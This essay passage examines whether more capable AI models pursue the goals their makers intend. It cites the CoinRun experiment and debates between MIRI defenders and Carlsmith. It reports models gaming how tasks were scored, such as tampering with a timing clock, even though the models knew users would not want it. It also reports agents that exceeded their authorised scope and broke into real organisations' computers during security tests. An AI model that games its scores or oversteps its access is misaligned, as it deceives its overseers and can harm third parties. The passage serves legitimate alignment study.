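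He also points out that fairly basic training has produced mostly good behaviour, which carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training examples. He argues that if people treat a chatbot's alarming outbursts as evidence that the problem is hard, they should treat the rarity of those outbursts as evidence that it is easier. When models misbehave, they mostly seem to pursue aims that people can recognise, such as completing a task or being helpful, and he had not yet seen a worrying case of a model pursuing a truly alien long-term goal.

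Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic, is far from confident that this will last. He thinks it plausible that current models have strange motives, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines cleverer than people. But he doesn't think the motives have to be exactly right. An image classifier can recognise cats well enough for practical use even if it labels some pictures differently from people. Similarly, a model could be safe if it did not resist correction or seize power in the situations it actually met. Getting the motives exactly right matters most for a machine that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can, and Carlsmith would rather engineers did not build one. His standard is easier to meet, but engineers would still have to meet it the first time a failure could be catastrophic.

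### Flaws that correct themselves

Defenders of MIRI's position also argue that greater capability would correct a model's false beliefs but not its bad goals, because only the false beliefs conflict with other things it learns. If flawed training data gives a model the habit of starting its answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2, its calculations will disagree with one another when it designs a bridge, so it has a reason to look for the mistake. If flawed ratings teach it to enjoy both helping people and making them dependent on it, nothing it learns about people or bridges will conflict with its enjoyment of their dependence. If it considers changing its goals, it will judge the change by the goals it already has.

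A critic replied that engineers can supply the missing correction, because a low score during training counts against a bad goal just as it counts against a false belief. If a model has learned never to lie but its teachers want exceptions, it will score poorly on those exceptions until it learns them. This holds whenever training includes cases in which the bad goal lowers the score. Teachers can provide such disambiguating examples only for the differences they have thought of and can judge correctly.

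In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player collects a coin. When they moved the coin after training, the program jumped past obstacles as well as before, but it tended to ignore the coin and run to the end of the level. Bad jumping had lost it reward in training, but preferring the end of the level to the coin had not, because the coin was there. Including a few training levels with a moved coin corrected the program, because that preference then lost it reward.

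In the CoinRun experiment, the program learned the wrong concept, something like "get to the end of the level", and acted on it competently. Nothing suggests that it had worked out what its makers wanted and ignored it. It had learned only from the game, so it had no background knowledge about what they might want. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a system can keep its skills in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal.

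### Models that can say what people wanted

Researchers can ask a language model what its users meant and compare its answer with its behaviour. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some models had exploited the way their tasks were scored. For example, a model asked to make a program faster can tamper with the clock that times it. When METR asked the models about such behaviour, they answered that users would not want it.

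Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a model having the right concept but not acting on it. The models used the intended concept when they judged the behaviour, but something else determined what they did during the task. This is probably because their training had rewarded high scores, including some that they got in ways nobody intended. The result also counts against Loosemore's expectation, since the models could recognise that their behaviour conflicted with their users' wishes and still did not correct themselves. Legg had said that a superintelligence might pursue the wrong thing because that was its goal, but not because it was confused, and these models do not seem to have been confused.

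However, a model that answers a question correctly afterwards may not have considered its users' wishes while it was working. People also take shortcuts, without thinking, that they would condemn if asked. A habit left over from training would explain the behaviour just as well as a lasting desire for high scores. Engineers might remove a habit by reminding the model of what users want at the right moment, but a reminder would do little to a model that already had those wishes in mind and was aiming at something else.

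In 2026 METR, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported on agents that had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into the computers of real organisations during security tests. These cases are more serious than tampering with a score, but they are harder to classify. An agent may wrongly believe that a system is part of the test, which would be a factual mistake. It may have too broad an idea of what its instructions permit, which would be a wrong concept. Or it may know that the system is off limits and attack it anyway. Some of the tests were misconfigured, which makes honest mistakes more plausible. But METR's account of one attack suggests that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. The reports don't clearly show that the agents had the wrong concept, or that they had the right one and ignored it.

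### When more capable models follow intentions better

More capable models follow people's intentions better in many ordinary tasks. GPT-4 usually did what Barnett meant even when his literal words allowed something else. On AmbiBench, only very large models trained on human feedback came close to people at following explicit instructions. Better reasoning and more background knowledge prevent misunderstandings, which cause many failures. But the improvement has limits. In *AM-Bench*, agents that finished a task with an unstated constraint always broke that constraint.

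A stronger model can fail less often overall but cheat more often. In an invented example, a weak model misunderstands 30 of 100 tasks and cheats on 2 others, while a stronger model misunderstands only 2 but is clever enough to cheat on 6. Total failures fall from 32 to 8, but the share due to cheating rises from about 6% to 75%. The stronger model follows users' intentions better, but its remaining failures are harder to prevent because explaining the task more clearly would not help with most of them.

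Good behaviour on ordinary tasks also doesn't show whether a model is directed by what people want or by what earns approval, since either kind of model would improve as it understood people better. Carlsmith is right that such behaviour is some evidence about a model's goals, because a model with a strange enough goal would probably have gone noticeably wrong by now. But tasks on which a model could score higher by ignoring its users' wishes are a better test, and the models in METR's 2025 report failed some of those even though they knew what their users wanted.
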